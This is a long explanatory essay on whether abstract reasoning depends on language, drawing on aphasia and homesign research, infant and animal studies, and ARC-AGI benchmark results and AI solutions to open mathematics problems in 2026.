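A patient can lose one part of reasoning and keep another. Baldo and colleagues mention a man with severely impaired grammar who could reason about false beliefs but did very badly at card sorting. So a typical patient may not keep every form of thought, even though Fedorenko and colleagues write that all tested forms can survive aphasia.

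The two groups disagree less about whether language is necessary for reasoning than their papers' titles suggest. Baldo and colleagues think language supports reasoning, probably because people use silent speech to keep information in mind and direct their attention, but they do not consider it indispensable.

### Talking while thinking

Researchers can test the role of silent speech in healthy people by interfering with it. In a typical experiment, people repeat a syllable aloud while solving problems. If they do worse than when they tap a rhythm instead, the researchers conclude that silent speech normally helps. Baldo and colleagues cite several experiments with this result, including some of their own, as evidence that language has a causal role in reasoning.

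The conclusion depends on tapping and speaking being equally hard when people do them alone, because any difficult second task can distract people. Kean and colleagues add that the spoken task must reliably interfere more than the other task, and that the other task must be able to disrupt something. They say many experiments don't meet these conditions. The experiments also differ a good deal, and the review *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* points out that choosing a suitable speaking task is not always easy.

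Kean and colleagues also argue that repeating syllables mainly occupies brain areas for producing and hearing speech, which are separate from the language network. A person can repeat "ta, ta, ta" without using grammar or meaning. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether thoughts are made of words and sentences.

This is good evidence against the view that we reason in sentences, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role for speech. A person reversing a list of numbers might say them silently to avoid forgetting them. That would use the brain areas that produce speech, but the language network could stay inactive, so scans of that network don't test this possibility.

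Even a well-designed interference experiment would normally show only that speech helps people reason. Baldo and colleagues describe one in which people had to repeat speech continuously while judging what someone else believed. They did worse, but still better than chance.

Kean and colleagues accept that the brain might use language too briefly for functional MRI to detect. Electrodes inside the skull, which some patients have for medical reasons, can record much faster changes. If these recordings showed short bursts of activity in the language network during reasoning, the next step would be to test whether disrupting those bursts causes mistakes.

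### Separate areas and a shared history

Lupyan and colleagues argue that separate brain areas can still influence each other. Vision is not a linguistic process, but hearing a word can help people see an object that would otherwise be invisible. Language might similarly affect reasoning even if people don't reason in language.

Kean and colleagues agree that the language network constantly exchanges information with the systems for reasoning and knowledge, but they don't think this makes the reasoning linguistic. A person who hears a syllogism needs language to understand it and to explain the answer, but can work out the answer with other systems.

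Researchers disagree more about how the brain's language network becomes separate from its systems for thinking. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that the separation develops with practice, in which case an adult's brain is a poor guide to how the adult learned to reason. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the two are already separate in young children. However, the youngest children in whom they report a specialized language network are about four and have already been learning language for years. Fedorenko and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how the network changes between six months and three years, when children start to connect words with meanings, because toddlers are hard to scan. So the evidence from young children doesn't refute Lupyan and colleagues' explanation.

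Kean and colleagues do not claim to have settled this question. They call language a powerful tool for compressing information and agree that it can help people learn abstract ideas, including logical ones. They compare this to learning from pictures, which doesn't mean that people later think with their visual system. They also suggest that words, like digits or diagrams, can help people store intermediate results during a task, but say nobody yet knows whether language is better for this than other tools.

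The full title of their paper refers to the language of thought, but the experiments don't show that thought has a language-like format. People might have solved the rule task with structured mental symbols, by picturing the numbers changing places, or by adapting a familiar pattern. Monti and colleagues allow that the abstract structure behind sentences, which linguists call logical form, might exist in many parts of the brain outside the language network. In that case, reasoning could share a format with language without using the areas that handle words and grammar. The results count against the idea that people think in English, but they don't settle what format human thought has or what a language model needs.

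S.A. and G.S. grew up with language and used it for more than four decades before their injuries. They may have needed it to learn about numbers, patterns and rules. Testing that would require studying adults who have never had a language.

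## Can minds that never had language form abstractions?

Some deaf people grow up with nobody who signs. They invent gestures, known as homesign, to communicate with their families, but never learn a conventional language. S.A. and G.S. lost language after decades of using it, whereas homesigners had none while they were learning to think. Deaf children who see a sign language from an early age develop at the usual pace, so deafness itself doesn't slow development. Infants and animals also provide evidence about which abstractions a mind can form without words.

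### Exact numbers

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four adult homesigners in Nicaragua. The homesigners had jobs, handled money and spent time with hearing friends, but none had attended school regularly. For comparison, the researchers tested four unschooled hearing Nicaraguans and two deaf users of American Sign Language. The experimenter explained the tasks to the American Sign Language users with the same gestures she used with the homesigners, to check that they were clear enough.

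In six tasks, participants had to match a number of disks or knocks on the fist. The homesigners were right 93% of the time for numbers up to three, but only 33% for larger ones. The hearing Nicaraguans got 91% of the larger numbers right and the deaf signers 94%, because they could count. The homesigners' wrong answers were usually close, and when the disks stayed in view, they were never off by more than one or two. The homesigners could have matched these sets perfectly by putting one disk next to each of the experimenter's, but they didn't.

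The homesigners understood more about number than you would think from these scores. In another task, the experimenter put objects in a box and held up the matching number of fingers. If she then only stirred the objects, or took one out and put it back, the homesigners nearly always (97%) held up the same number of fingers. If she removed one or doubled the number, they always changed their answer, usually in the right direction. They knew that a set has an exact number and what changes it, but they had no reliable way to work out that number.

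The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have a full language but no words for exact numbers. They too match larger sets only approximately, unless they can easily pair the objects off one by one. This could be because their way of life rarely calls for exact numbers, but that wouldn't explain the homesigners' results, since they live among people who count and use money every day. Both groups lack a counting sequence such as "one, two, three". The hearing Nicaraguans had one and did well, even though they had not been to school.

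Nicaraguan Sign Language provides a further test. Deaf children created it after a school in Managua brought them together in the late 1970s, and its number signs became standard only in the early 1990s. Deaf adults in Nicaragua therefore differ in whether and when they learned to count. Flaherty and Senghas (2011), in *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, gave 30 deaf and ten hearing people 11 matching and counting tasks. According to Columbia University's *Numbers and Numerosity*, adults who had not memorized a counting sequence could not accurately track items that appeared one after another. Those who had learned one as adults could, though they made more mistakes than those who had learned as children. Even a simple sequence that used six fingers for six was enough. Some adults who couldn't count still worked out the exact size of large sets in certain situations,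 so there may be another way to arrive at exact numbers.

A counting sequence is a set of symbols, but only a small part of a language. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that tally marks, written digits or an abacus might serve the same purpose. People also seem to need the sequence whenever they want an exact large number, not just while learning about numbers. When the hearing Nicaraguans saw a card for only a second or two, too briefly to count the objects on it, they got about 34% of the larger numbers right, compared with about 31% for the homesigners.

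### Where things are

In *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues (2013) first asked whether young homesigners have gestures for spatial relations. Five deaf children in Istanbul and ten hearing children described short videos, such as one of a toolbox moving onto the roof of a bus. Both groups often described the movement, but only 3% of the deaf children's gestured sentences showed where one object ended up in relation to the other, compared with 28% of the hearing children's spoken sentences.

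The researchers then gave 13 deaf homesigning children and 13 hearing children the three-level box task, in which children use the winning card's place in one box to find the winning card in another. American preschoolers had done better at this when they heard words like "top" and "middle", but this time nobody used such words. The two groups had almost identical scores on a test of fitting shapes together mentally, and the deaf children were on average eight months older.

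| | Homesigners | Hearing children |
|---|---|---|
| Found the winner among plain cards | 45% | 74% |
| Found the winner when the patterns on the cards were misleading | 42% | 54% |
| Remembered where the first winner was | 64% | 87% |

A child who guessed would find the winner a third of the time. Memory explains only part of the gap, because the deaf children did worse even on the trials where they remembered the first location correctly (46%, compared with 67%).

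Gentner and colleagues conclude that a language with words for spatial relations helps children reason about them. Their data don't show that such words are necessary. With plain cards, three of the deaf children found the winner at least five times out of six, which a child who guessed would do less than 2% of the time. No deaf child did this with the misleading patterns, but only four hearing children did. The researchers also assumed that the children in the box task had no gestures for spatial relations because the first group had almost none, but only two children took part in both studies.

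Other evidence is consistent with the averages. Gentner and colleagues describe a 13-year-old deaf boy who had reached the United States with no conventional language. He could show with gestures how many objects were in a picture, but not that a cat was on top of a dog, and he failed a task in which he had to find his way after being disoriented. In Nicaragua, the first users of the country's sign language described locations less consistently than signers who learned it ten years later, and they did worse on similar tasks.

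### What other people believe

Psychologists test whether someone understands false beliefs by asking them to predict what a mistaken person will do. Most children pass at around four or five. The usual tests rely on a story, so a homesigner might fail just because they didn't follow it.

*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) describes a test that used almost no language. Each participant saw plates of one, two and four cookies, chose the plate of four, and found that those cookies were ceramic. They also picked a matchbox to light a candle or cigarette and found a key inside. Another person, who seemed to know none of this, then faced the same choices, and the participant earned money for correctly predicting what that person would pick. A participant who understands false beliefs should predict that the other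 person will pick the ceramic cookies and the matchbox with the key.

In a separate task, the experimenter photographed a toy duck, replaced it with a truck, and asked what the picture would show. Like a false belief, the photograph doesn't match the current situation, but answering the question doesn't require thinking about another person's mind.

| Passed | Homesigners | First users of Nicaraguan Sign Language | Hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling |
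|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Cookies | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners could also work out what another person sees from a different position. But they predicted that the newcomer would choose what they themselves now knew to be right, such as a padlock for the matchbox, so their answers were not random. Gagne and Coppola conclude that without a shared language, a lifetime of watching other people is not enough to understand false beliefs.

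The groups are too small for such a firm conclusion. Four of the eight Spanish speakers passed the cookie test, and none of the four homesigners did. If language made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance that all four people who passed would be Spanish speakers. Half of the Spanish speakers failed even though they had a full language from birth, so the test must also measure something else. One possibility, which Gagne and Coppola mention, is that deaf people may expect a hearing person to know about the trick because they often find that hearing people know things they don't.

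Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed deaf Nicaraguans over two years. Adults who had learned the early form of the sign language used few signs for mental states, such as "know" and "think", and failed a false-belief test that required little language. Those whose language developed during the study also got better at understanding false beliefs. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups because the same people changed. However, new friends or experiences might have improved both abilities.

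A later study in Peru had more participants but less clear results. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, tested 35 deaf people aged 6 to 22 with 0 to 16 years of language experience. All but one passed the photograph test, while only 7 passed the cookie test and 11 the matchbox test. Older participants with more language experience were more likely to pass the cookie test. Language experience did not predict success on the matchbox test, so the title overstates the findings.

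In *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, the philosopher Endre Begby (2023) doubts that these tests show a general problem with understanding other minds. Begby points out that homesigners make sure the other person is looking before they gesture, and repeat or change a gesture that the person hasn't understood. This seems to require some idea of what the other person knows. It may not require the idea of a false belief, since someone can notice that another person is confused without thinking that person is mistaken.

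If language matters for reasoning about other people's beliefs, it probably matters for learning to do it. Some people with severe aphasia can still reason about false beliefs, and Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language is important at first because we learn what others think mainly from what they tell us.

### What else homesigners lack

Homesigners miss out on conversation as well as words and grammar. Their relatives don't fully share the gestures, so homesigners have few explanations, stories or arguments to learn from. The comparisons with unschooled Spanish speakers suggest that lack of schooling doesn't explain the results for exact numbers, but they can't rule out lack of conversation. No comparison of this kind can separate language from conversation, because people converse through language. The results are good evidence that people need language, in practice, to acquire some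 abilities easily, but they don't show that the same information could reach them only through sentences.

*Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) reports that deaf children who learned their first language late had trouble even with very small numbers of objects. Infants can represent such quantities, so language can't be necessary for doing so. But the study suggests that going without language for longer than usual may change how this ability works.

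### Reasoning before speech

In *Prelinguistic relational concepts* (2015), Ferry, Hespos and Gentner showed babies aged seven and nine months either pairs of identical toys or pairs of different toys. After seeing four distinct pairs, the babies recognized the relation in pairs of new toys, but one pair was not enough. This fits Gentner's theory that comparing cases helps people notice what the cases have in common, and suggests that such comparison doesn't depend on knowing the words "same" and "different".

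Infants may also reason by elimination. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018), in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, showed 12- and 19-month-olds an animation in which a cup scooped up one of two objects with identical tops, leaving only the top visible above the rim. When the other object came into view, an observer could work out which one was in the cup. The infants looked longer if the cup turned out to hold the wrong object, as if this surprised them.

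Some older children fail a harder test. Mody and Carey (2016), in *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, hid one sticker in each of two pairs of cups and showed the child that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a sticker, while each cup in the remaining pair has only an even chance. Children aged three to five tended to choose the certain cup, but children of two and a half did not. This test is harder than one with a single pair of cups, where a child can succeed by avoiding the empty cup without concluding that the other must contain the sticker.

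Both results can be right, because the infants only had to react to a surprising outcome, whereas the two-year-olds had to remember two hiding places and choose between a certainty and a possibility. Children of two and a half already talk, so their failure isn't simply due to a lack of language. Monkeys provide better evidence that this kind of reasoning doesn't require language. In *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys* (2021), Ferrigno, Huang and Cantlon found that monkeys looking for hidden food chose as if they had worked out where it must be, rather than just avoiding the empty place.

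### Same, different and relations between relations

Even insects can learn a simple relation that is not tied to particular colors, patterns or smells. In *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect* (Giurfa et al., 2001), honeybees learned to find sugar in a maze by choosing the path marked with the color they had seen at the entrance. They then matched black-and-white patterns in the same way, and bees trained on smells could match colors. Other bees learned to choose the path whose mark differed from the one at the entrance.

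A relational matching task is harder. The animal sees a pair of identical objects, say two cups, and must choose between a pair of identical shoes and a mismatched pair, a lock and a ball. Neither pair contains a cup, so the animal has to match the relation between the objects.

Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees judge relations between relations*, tested whether three chimpanzees with no language training could match pairs of objects by whether the objects in each pair were the same or different. The animals had earlier learned to pick one plastic token for pairs of identical objects and another for pairs of different ones. They matched the relations even though the experimenters rewarded every choice, so they couldn't have learned the answers during the test. They did as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee with years of training in an artificial language. Chimpanzees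 without token training had failed such tasks, although young ones handled objects in ways that suggested they noticed the relations.

Tokens may make the task easier by letting a chimpanzee replace a relation with an object. If two cups and two shoes both remind it of the same token, it only has to match one token with another. Gentner (2016) argues in *Language as cognitive tool kit* that relational concepts are hard to acquire and that words for relations help people learn them. Tokens seem to have helped the chimpanzees in a similar way, without grammar or conversation.

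Other animals have since matched relations without tokens. Fagot and Thompson reported in 2011 that six of 29 baboons learned to do it after thousands of trials. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (2015), Smirnova and colleagues trained two hooded crows only to match identical items, and both birds then matched relations without further training. So although symbols helped chimpanzees, some species can do this kind of matching without them. The crows' earlier training might have drawn their attention to sameness, much as the tokens did for the chimpanzees.

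Before the baboon and crow studies, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued in *Darwin's mistake* that an animal can succeed at this kind of matching without reasoning about relations between relations. They accept that animals can learn perceptible relations, such as two things looking alike. But an animal might give each pair a rough score for how much its items vary, and choose the pair whose score is closest to the sample pair's. A pair of identical cups and a pair of identical shoes would both score zero. The animal would only be comparing two quantities, and wouldn't need a general ability to compare relations such as "causes" or "is the parent of".

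The crows applied what they had learned to new kinds of pairs at once. Either an abstraction or variation scores would let them do this, so the crow results don't refute the objection. A better test would use relations that differ in more than how alike the items are. For instance, an animal might have to match a large square and a small square with a dark circle and a light circle in that order, not the reverse.

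Penn and colleagues think the gap between humans and other animals is too deep for language or culture alone to explain. They also think humans come much closer than other animals to being what Newell and Simon called a physical symbol system. If they are right, a chimpanzee's failure may be due to its brain rather than its lack of words.

### Squares and irregular shapes

Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2021) proposed another boundary between humans and other animals in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*. They asked people to find the odd one out among six four-sided shapes. The odd shape always had one corner moved by the same distance, but people found it more easily when the shapes were regular, with right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. French kindergartners and Himba adults in Namibia without formal education also showed this effect, but baboons did not,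 even after long training. A neural network for recognizing images could account for the baboons' results, but only a model that described shapes with symbols could account for the humans' results.

Crows have since shown the effect. Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025), in *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, trained two carrion crows to peck the odd one out among six images, such as a crescent among stars. In their first ten trials with only four-sided shapes, one bird got 50% right and the other 60%, where guessing would give 17%. Over dozens of rounds, both did better with more regular shapes. This pattern appeared in the first half of the test and changed little afterwards, so the birds probably did not learn it from the rewards.

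The crows had an easier task than the baboons. Schmidbauer and colleagues moved the corner by 75% of the average distance between corners, compared with 33% for the baboons, and trained the birds to a stricter standard. Baboons might succeed with larger differences, so the two studies don't show that crows are better at geometry. But the crow results show that an animal can have the effect without words or training with symbols.

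The crows may not see shapes as people do. A bent corner could simply stand out more in a square, and the birds could then spot it without an abstract idea of parallel sides or right angles. Comparing their mistakes with those of an image-recognition network would help distinguish these explanations. The Himba adults and the kindergartners had little or no schooling, but they did have a language. Testing homesigners on the same shapes would show whether people need language to develop this sense of geometry.

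## How well do current AI models work out unfamiliar rules?

Researchers test infants and crows without words because neither can follow spoken instructions. The ARC-AGI puzzles avoid words because their designers want to test how well a solver handles unfamiliar rules, regardless of how much it has read. On the newest version, the best language models' scores rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November.

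### Three generations of puzzles

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence. Each task consists of a few pairs of colored grids and one last grid without a partner. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the last grid. In a simple task, the rule might be to fill in every closed outline. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve several steps. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which runs the tests, found that people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2.

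ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions, and so has to discover both the goal and the rules. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

In a game called cd82, the screen shows a bucket and, at the top left, a target pattern. One key turns the bucket and another dips it in paint. A player who tries the keys soon notices both effects, but to win, the player must also work out that the bucket's direction controls which side gets the paint, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains. The bucket has to be turned to match the target before it is dipped. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, eight of the 11 people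 who tried the game completed all six levels, and two never got past the second level.

All three generations assume only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as the ideas that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical, and that some things act with purpose. The games contain no letters or digits, no pictures of familiar things such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". Without these restrictions, a model could do well by recalling something from its training text.

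The games also have to differ from one another, and the Foundation checks this with a form of description length. If a single program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

Although the puzzles contain no language, the models learned from text, receive each screen as text and reply in text. A high score therefore shows that a model can solve wordless puzzles, but not that it can solve them without using language.

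### Counting actions

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player takes as well as how many levels they complete. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out, the score for a completed level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 gets 100% and one that takes 20 gets 25%. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so a model can think for as long as it likes. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first is worth one twenty-first of the total and the last is worth six times as much.

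A model that completes only the first level of such a game at human speed gets 4.8% for the game. If it does this in one game out of 11 and completes nothing else, its overall score is 0.43%, which is what GPT-5.5 scored in the spring.

The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but changed this because one lucky run could set the standard. The forum user momom2 objected that the baseline still leaves out everyone who failed. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people completed each one. Players completed every level in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored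 48% on these games. An AI that scores 100% is therefore much better than the average tester and about as efficient as a typical person who succeeds.

### From below 1% to 100%

Scores on the first two generations rose slowly at first and then quickly. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model a year later, Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%.

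Some of this progress may come from practice. The Foundation believes that developers have, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many similar grids that the models no longer need to adapt much to a new one. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 called green 3 and magenta 6, which is the numbering ARC-AGI uses, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster still. The table combines the Foundation's launch figures, the spring analysis and ARC Prize's *Results*.

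| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Most of the rise came in the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and part of it is due to a change in how ARC Prize runs the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the foundation released on December 4. In the standard set-up, which ARC Prize uses to compare developers on equal terms, GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. Even these scores are far above any from the spring.

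Many smaller and open models scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-3. In October and November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on grids like those in ARC-AGI-2, the length of the ARC-AGI-3 games, or the need to explore them could explain this gap. All these models learned from huge amounts of text, so training on language is not enough to do well on the games.

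Open models can do much better as part of a larger system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. For each game, the system tests guesses with short runs of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it can consult later. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using a single graphics processor. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so it is unclear from the result how much the written rules contributed. In the competition's ARC-AGI-2 track, a much smaller model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69%.

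### What went wrong in the spring

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the public games to find out why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had done so badly. The most common problem was that a model recognized an action's effect but not its purpose. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the target, and scored 0%.

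The models also mistook the games for others in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a sand simulation or as Flood-It, a game where the player fills a board with one color. It mistook another game for Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

A model could even complete a level with a mistaken theory of the rules. In a game called ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions using the theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that this mistake didn't matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things, and Opus kept using a version of the same theory until the end.

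According to ARC Prize, Opus compressed what it saw into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing at all. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect, but then went on considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of acting on it.

The analysis suggests that a ready-made abstraction can do harm. "This is Breakout" is a very short description of a game, but by the measure of description length it is a bad compression, because it doesn't predict what happens next. A model that has learned many abstractions from text also needs a way to reject the ones that don't fit.

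The evidence for the diagnosis has some weaknesses. ARC Prize had AI coding tools compare each model's written reasoning with a correct strategy, and a person then checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the normal test, so ARC Prize ran the model again in a mode that produced more explanation. The description of how GPT-5.5 failed therefore comes from different runs than its score.

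### What a model can carry from one move to the next

OpenAI found another explanation for low scores when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of its July model. The official test discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared too. In effect, the model had to work out the game again at each move.

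OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test.

GPT-5.5 tended to return to theories it had already considered, as we would expect from a system that keeps losing its reasoning. Forgetting may therefore partly explain what ARC Prize called a failure to compress. But OpenAI tested a later model, so its experiment doesn't show how much better GPT-5.5 would have done if it had kept its reasoning.

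Chollet accepted the new settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them, but not software built for the benchmark. The Foundation had already seen such software produce misleading scores. One program raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

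ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now has two set-ups. In the Standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it also keeps its reasoning state, and the software compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two set-ups for Astra, a version of GPT-6, on non-public games. The developer's settings control how much the model reasons.

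| Reasoning setting | Notes only | Preserved reasoning state |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The setting made almost no difference when reasoning was preserved but a large difference when the model had only notes, perhaps because it then had to reason more at every move to reconstruct its understanding.

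A model on the "none" setting can still write text in its replies, and the set-up carries that text forward, so the 96.7% doesn't establish that Astra can solve the games without reasoning in words. With notes only, the "none" setting cost $49,791, nearly twice as much as "max", so the model was not doing less work overall.

It isn't clear why preserved reasoning helps on the "none" setting. If "none" switches private reasoning off, there is nothing to preserve, and the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from compaction or some other difference between the set-ups. The model may instead still reason privately, in which case the setting's name is misleading. ARC Prize doesn't say which is right, or why the model did better on "none" than on "low" when it had only its notes.

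The preserved state is also hidden from ARC Prize, so nobody outside OpenAI can check what it contains. OpenAI describes private "reasoning messages" that its software keeps and summarizes, which sounds more like text than lists of numbers. The comparison shows that memory matters a great deal in these games, but it provides no evidence about whether the remembered reasoning consists of words.

### A notation of the model's own

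With preserved reasoning and the "max" setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need more exploration than people even in games it could solve. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

Astra was efficient only in its use of actions. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

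ARC Prize was struck by Astra's notes, which were more precise and compact than other models'. In a game called s5i5, the player changes the lengths of colored mechanisms and rotates them. Only four of the 11 people who tried it completed it. In one note, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colors, so this is a plan to change the lengths of two mechanisms in a certain order. Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", records where to click to rotate something. In a different game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to track the player's position and what the player was carrying.

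These notes consist of symbols and are strongly compressed. A full screen has 4,096 cells, each with 16 possible colors, and takes 16,384 bits to store without compression. The note about turn 5 has 37 characters, or 296 bits at eight bits per character. It leaves out nearly everything on the screen and keeps what Astra needed for its plan. It mixes English with what looks like algebra or computer code, so natural language was evidently not the only useful medium.

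None of this shows that Astra needed symbols. The set-up lets a model carry forward only text, so any notes it kept had to consist of symbols. ARC Prize also didn't compare Astra with versions that had to write in plain English or couldn't take notes. A better test would be to delete or scramble some of the notes during a game and see whether Astra then makes the corresponding mistakes. The notation also isn't entirely new, because Astra's equals signs and coordinates are conventions that must have appeared in its training data.

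The scores suggest that the notes were useful but incomplete. Preserving the hidden reasoning added at least 35 percentage points at every setting, but it would have added little if the notes had contained everything that mattered.

In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Like DreamCoder, it built a library of reusable routines, but within a single game and without a built-in procedure for finding shared parts. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

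### Why ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had general intelligence. It still held this view after testing Astra, although it called the result meaningful progress. Its main reason is that the benchmark's games are much simpler than the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal that a player can reach. Real problems are often open-ended, and part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a solution.

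The score also needs caution because it counts only actions within the game, while Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account a system's earlier knowledge and practice. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, as the Foundation believes happened with the earlier grids. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and making them unlike the public ones. In its analysis of Astra, it doesn't discuss whether OpenAI had trained the model on such games. Even a model that gets the right answer may not have found the rule the designers intended.

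The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organizers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

### Open problems in mathematics

Research mathematics already provides a test of this kind, because a model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November, working with unreleased Claude models.

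In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), these include 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems.

One might suspect that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can take more computing power than insight. In the 18th century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. Two mathematicians refuted this in 1966 by having a computer try many combinations, until it found that

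$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

A search like this can refute a statement about all numbers, but it can't prove one, because there are infinitely many cases to check. A proof has to use something that all the cases share.

OpenAI's results don't support the suspicion, since Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 (21%). This share is only a rough guide to how much abstraction the work required, because some counterexamples take great ingenuity to construct and some proofs consist largely of checking a long list of cases.

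OpenAI's model still failed at most of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, which is about 230 problems, or 6% of those it attempted. Each result averaged about three hours of ordinary computing, so the successes didn't depend on enormous searches.

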